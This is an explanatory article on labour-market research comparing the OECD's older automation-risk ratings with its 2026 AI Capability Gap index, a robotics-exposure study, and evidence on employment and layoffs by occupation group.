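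The share of workers at high risk varies by region, from under 1% in Greater London to almost 29% in La Guajira, Colombia. In 22 of 28 countries, the capital region has the lowest share.

### Exposure to generative AI

To measure exposure to generative AI, the OECD adapted a 2023 method by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. In the OECD's version, an occupation is exposed if at least 20% of its tasks are exposed, and highly exposed if at least 50% are.

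Assuming a model like GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, about 26% of workers in OECD countries were exposed to generative AI and only 1% were highly exposed. If firms also had software built around such models, for example to connect them to company data, about 70% would be exposed and almost 40% highly exposed. The lower figures are out of date because both the models and the software have improved a lot.

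The pattern across workers is nearly the opposite of the one for automation risk:

- In urban areas, 32% of workers are exposed to generative AI, compared with 21% elsewhere. Earlier automation mostly affected regions outside the big cities.
- Highly educated workers are more than twice as exposed as less educated ones. By the 2021 ratings, less educated workers had an automation risk 60% to 70% higher than highly educated workers.
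- The share of tasks that generative AI can speed up is 4 percentage points higher for women than for men. Men's jobs had the higher automation risk in every region the OECD studied.

Part of this reversal comes from a change in what is measured. The 2021 experts rated how far technology could replicate a skill, while the newer measure counts tasks that a person could do faster with AI. Under the newer measure, a translator who works twice as fast with AI is exposed even if the translator is still needed. Felten and colleagues had already found high exposure among educated workers before ChatGPT was released.

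### The OECD's new exposure measure

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, May 2026) compares what AI can do with what each occupation requires. It came from the OECD's education research centre, which also ran the expert trials that Kalamova described.

The measure uses the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, there are nine indicators. Two cover dealing with people (language and social interaction), four cover thinking (problem-solving, creativity, critical thinking, and learning and memory), and three cover the physical world (vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence). Each is a five-level scale that ends at full human equivalence. The OECD developed the scales with more than 50 outside experts and used evidence on AI performance to place current systems on them. In 2025, AI was between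 level 2 and level 3 across the scales.

The next step is to decide what level each job needs. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* describes a plan to ask people who know the jobs, then use AI and statistical methods to extend their answers to the rest of O*NET. In its worked example, adapting lessons to pupils with different needs requires a teacher to have roughly level 4 in problem-solving and level 5 in language and social interaction, well above what AI had reached.

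The AI Capability Gap index measures how far AI falls short of an occupation's requirements, so a smaller gap means higher exposure. Scores for occupation groups go up to 6.4, more than a single five-level scale could produce, so the index evidently combines shortfalls from several domains. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026), the index covers roughly 900 occupations. Billing clerks, word processors, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers score at or near zero. Chief executives, psychiatrists, firefighters, judges and anaesthesiologists have some of the largest gaps.

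This fixes one of the main weaknesses of the 2022 score, which rated manual dexterity the same in an orange packer's job as in a surgeon's. On the new scales, the surgeon's job can require a higher level of manipulation than AI has reached, while the packer's does not.

The new measure is also easier to update. If AI moves up a level on one scale, the OECD can recalculate every gap without asking experts about 98 skills again. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities advanced by one level, computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences would also become highly exposed.

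However, the new measure is less detailed than the 2021 survey. It has one scale for manipulation, for instance, while the survey had separate ratings for finger dexterity and manual dexterity. It also still depends on people's judgement of what level a job needs and what level AI has reached.

### Which occupation groups moved

The table compares the 2022 ranking with the gap scores that InvestmentNews reports. Office work, production, food preparation and sales have the four smallest gaps, in that order, so every other group must have a gap of at least 2.6.

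| Occupation group | Automation risk, 2022 ranking | AI Capability Gap, 2026 (smaller means more exposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | Among the highest | At least 2.6 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | Among the highest | At least 2.6 |
| Production | High | 2.0 |
| Transportation | High | At least 2.6 |
| Office and administrative support | Outside the top four | 0.8 |
| Food preparation and serving | Outside the top four | 2.5 |
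| Sales | Outside the top four | 2.6 |
| Legal | Outside the top four | 5.8 |
| Education | Outside the top four | 5.8 |
| Management | Among the lowest | At least 2.6 |
| Community and social service | Among the lowest | 6.4 |

Production workers are near the top of both rankings, and community and social service workers are at the bottom of both. The rankings differ most on office work, which has by far the smallest gap in 2026 but was not one of the four riskiest groups in 2022.

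Generative AI is an obvious explanation for office work's rise, but probably not the only one. Office work was already near the top in 2019, when Duckworth and colleagues asked experts about tasks instead of general skills, so some of the rise may come from the change in method.

Construction, farming and transportation all rank lower in 2026 than in 2022. Digital Watch reports larger gaps for jobs with a lot of "non-standardised physical activity", which is common on building sites. This strengthens the suspicion that the 2022 average overstated the risk for construction.

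### Robots and manual work

*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, October 2026) seems at first to support the 2022 ranking. It adapts the method that Seamans had earlier developed with Felten and Raj. A language model extracted 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, from 78 academic, industry and standards documents. A second model then rated how closely each capability related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 to 4. It rated each pair 20 times, five times from each of four assumed points of view, such as a robotics engineer's or an occupational therapist's.

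For each ability, the researchers divided the average ratings by four and added them up over the 16 capabilities. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of these totals:

*E* = (*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*₅₂*R*₅₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₅₂)

Here *R*₁ is the total for the first ability, and *w*₁ is its weight in the occupation. The weight is O*NET's importance rating multiplied by its level rating, each rescaled to a maximum of 1. The researchers then standardised the results for 774 occupations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

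The four most exposed groups are construction and extraction (1.12), farming, fishing and forestry (1.07), transportation (1.01) and production (0.98). The same four groups ranked highest in 2022. Management scores −0.92, and community and social service scores −1.04. Across 22 groups, the ranking is almost the reverse of the one for exposure to language models, with a correlation of −0.93.

But this support is weaker than it looks. The study measures whether a job uses abilities that robots are meant to have, not whether robots can do the work, so physical jobs are bound to rank near the top. Oddly, the level rating makes a job that needs exceptional dexterity look more exposed to robotics, because it gives dexterity more weight. Airline pilots rank 14th of the 774 occupations. Sartor and colleagues recognise this limitation and call their scores an upper bound on where physical automation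 could affect work.

The study does show that the 2022 ranking identified jobs with a lot of work that robots could take over if they become good enough. This is useful because most measures of exposure to language models leave out physical work.

Lassébie and Quintini's experts thought that finger and manual dexterity had become easier to automate. But five years later, Sartor and colleagues write that humanoid robots have not yet proved capable of useful manipulation work, although they expect that heavy investment and better training data could change this quickly. Their remark doesn't cover industrial arms, but arms fixed to a factory floor are of little use for work such as roofing.

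### The 2021 bottlenecks in 2026

The main bottlenecks in 2021 were complex problem-solving, high-level management and social interaction. They have not held up equally well.

**Complex problem-solving** now looks too broad for a single rating. The OECD describes an AI system at the midpoint of its problem-solving scale as strong in natural science, medicine and engineering but more limited in social and ethical reasoning. The leading models of 2026 fit the technical part of that description, so the 2021 rating is probably out of date for an engineer's problems, though it may still be about right for a head teacher handling a dispute between parents.

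Results on real work tasks are similarly uneven. In a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, workers with relevant experience judged whether they would accept language models' answers to tasks from their field. From those results, Sartor and colleagues calculated that models could complete 52% of tasks in computing and mathematics without human edits, but only 12% in construction and extraction. Models could save time on 85% of legal tasks, but workers accepted only 49.8% of the answers, the lowest rate of any occupational group. These figures cover 41 models released from 2023 to 2025. Across all groups, the acceptance rate was about 60% for all the models and 70% for the best models in late 2025, so models at the end of 2026 would probably do better than these figures.

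**Social interaction** has resisted automation the most, at least in the OECD's assessment. Community and social service jobs have the largest capability gap of any group. The teaching example requires level 5 in social interaction, while AI in 2025 was no higher than about level 3. Those levels are more than a year old, so the gap may have narrowed.

The evidence on management conflicts. In the 2026 measure, chief executives are among the workers furthest from AI's capabilities. In 2024, the OECD classed over 70% of management occupations as highly exposed to generative AI and low in complementarity, meaning that AI was relatively likely to replace the work rather than support it. Both findings could be right, because "management" includes both chief executives and people who mostly handle schedules, budgets and reports. If so, the risk varies widely between management jobs, even though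 the average score for managers is low.

### The ratings still in circulation

In July 2026, *研究报告：体力劳动也无法免疫AI冲击*, an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, reported that new OECD research had found manual workers at high risk of automation. It listed workers in construction and extraction; farming, fishing and forestry; production; and material moving. Social work and management were at lower risk.

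CBINEWS did not name the report, but it was most likely *Skills in the AI Age*, which the OECD published on 8 July, according to MLex's *Governments must help workers better adapt to changes in AI age* (2026). That report cites Lassébie and Quintini's study, and the groups in the CBINEWS article match the top and bottom of the 2022 ranking. They do not match the OECD's own exposure measure from two months earlier, in which office workers come first. The July finding therefore probably comes from the 2021 ratings, although the citation and the matching groups don't prove it. Until someone shows otherwise, it shouldn't count as new evidence that the 2022 ranking was right.

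The CBINEWS article also shows how confusing the two kinds of measure are when they appear together. It lists farming among the occupations at high risk of automation, then lists farm labourers among the manual workers whom AI affects least. Both statements make sense if the first covers all automation technologies and the second only AI, but a reader couldn't tell that from the article.

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly also still cites the 27% figure, in a text linked to a draft resolution from September 2026 (PACE, 2026). The text correctly describes the figure as the share of employment in occupations at the highest risk of automation, but the ratings behind it were almost five years old by then.

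### What has happened to employment

The OECD compared the 2021 ratings with regional employment from 2011 to 2019. Regions with more high-risk jobs did not lose more jobs than other regions or create jobs more slowly. Total employment fell in 42 regions, but high-risk occupations lost more jobs than the rest in only 11 of these, and accounted for the whole loss in only six. A 10% higher share of jobs at risk was also associated with 1.1% more productivity growth a year.

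This is consistent with Georgieff and Milanez's finding that high-risk occupations grew more slowly than others. A region's total employment can rise if it gains more care workers than it loses machine operators. The OECD points out that the new jobs may not have gone to the people who lost the old ones.

The most direct evidence for the period since ChatGPT's release comes from the OECD's 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries. *The employment impact of AI*, published on 1 December 2026, finds no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Few firms said AI had played a major role in staff cuts, and most did not expect it to lead to cuts in the near future, but many workers were worried about their jobs. The risk appeared larger for low-skilled workers, people early in their careers and employees of large firms.

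American figures on layoffs look less reassuring. Employers announced 45,849 job cuts in June 2026 and attributed 14,029 of them to AI, according to CBINEWS, which cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Technology companies made the most cuts. The two sources are compatible, because a few large firms can announce thousands of layoffs while most employers make none. Both rely on employers' own explanations for job cuts, and an employer may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales.

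Neither source is a good test of the 2022 ranking. The higher risk for low-skilled workers fits the ranking, since they are especially likely to work in the highest-risk occupations. But the ranking could not have shown the higher risk for people early in their careers, because it gives everyone in an occupation the same score. The surveys are also about AI, while the high scores for construction and farming depend on robots and older machines as well. If builders keep their jobs while firms adopt chatbots, that does little to show whether the experts were right about machines on building sites.

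Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, reports that official American projections show demand for electricians, who belong to the construction group, growing through 2035. Demand for a job can grow even when technology can do more of it, though these projections could turn out wrong if robots improve quickly.
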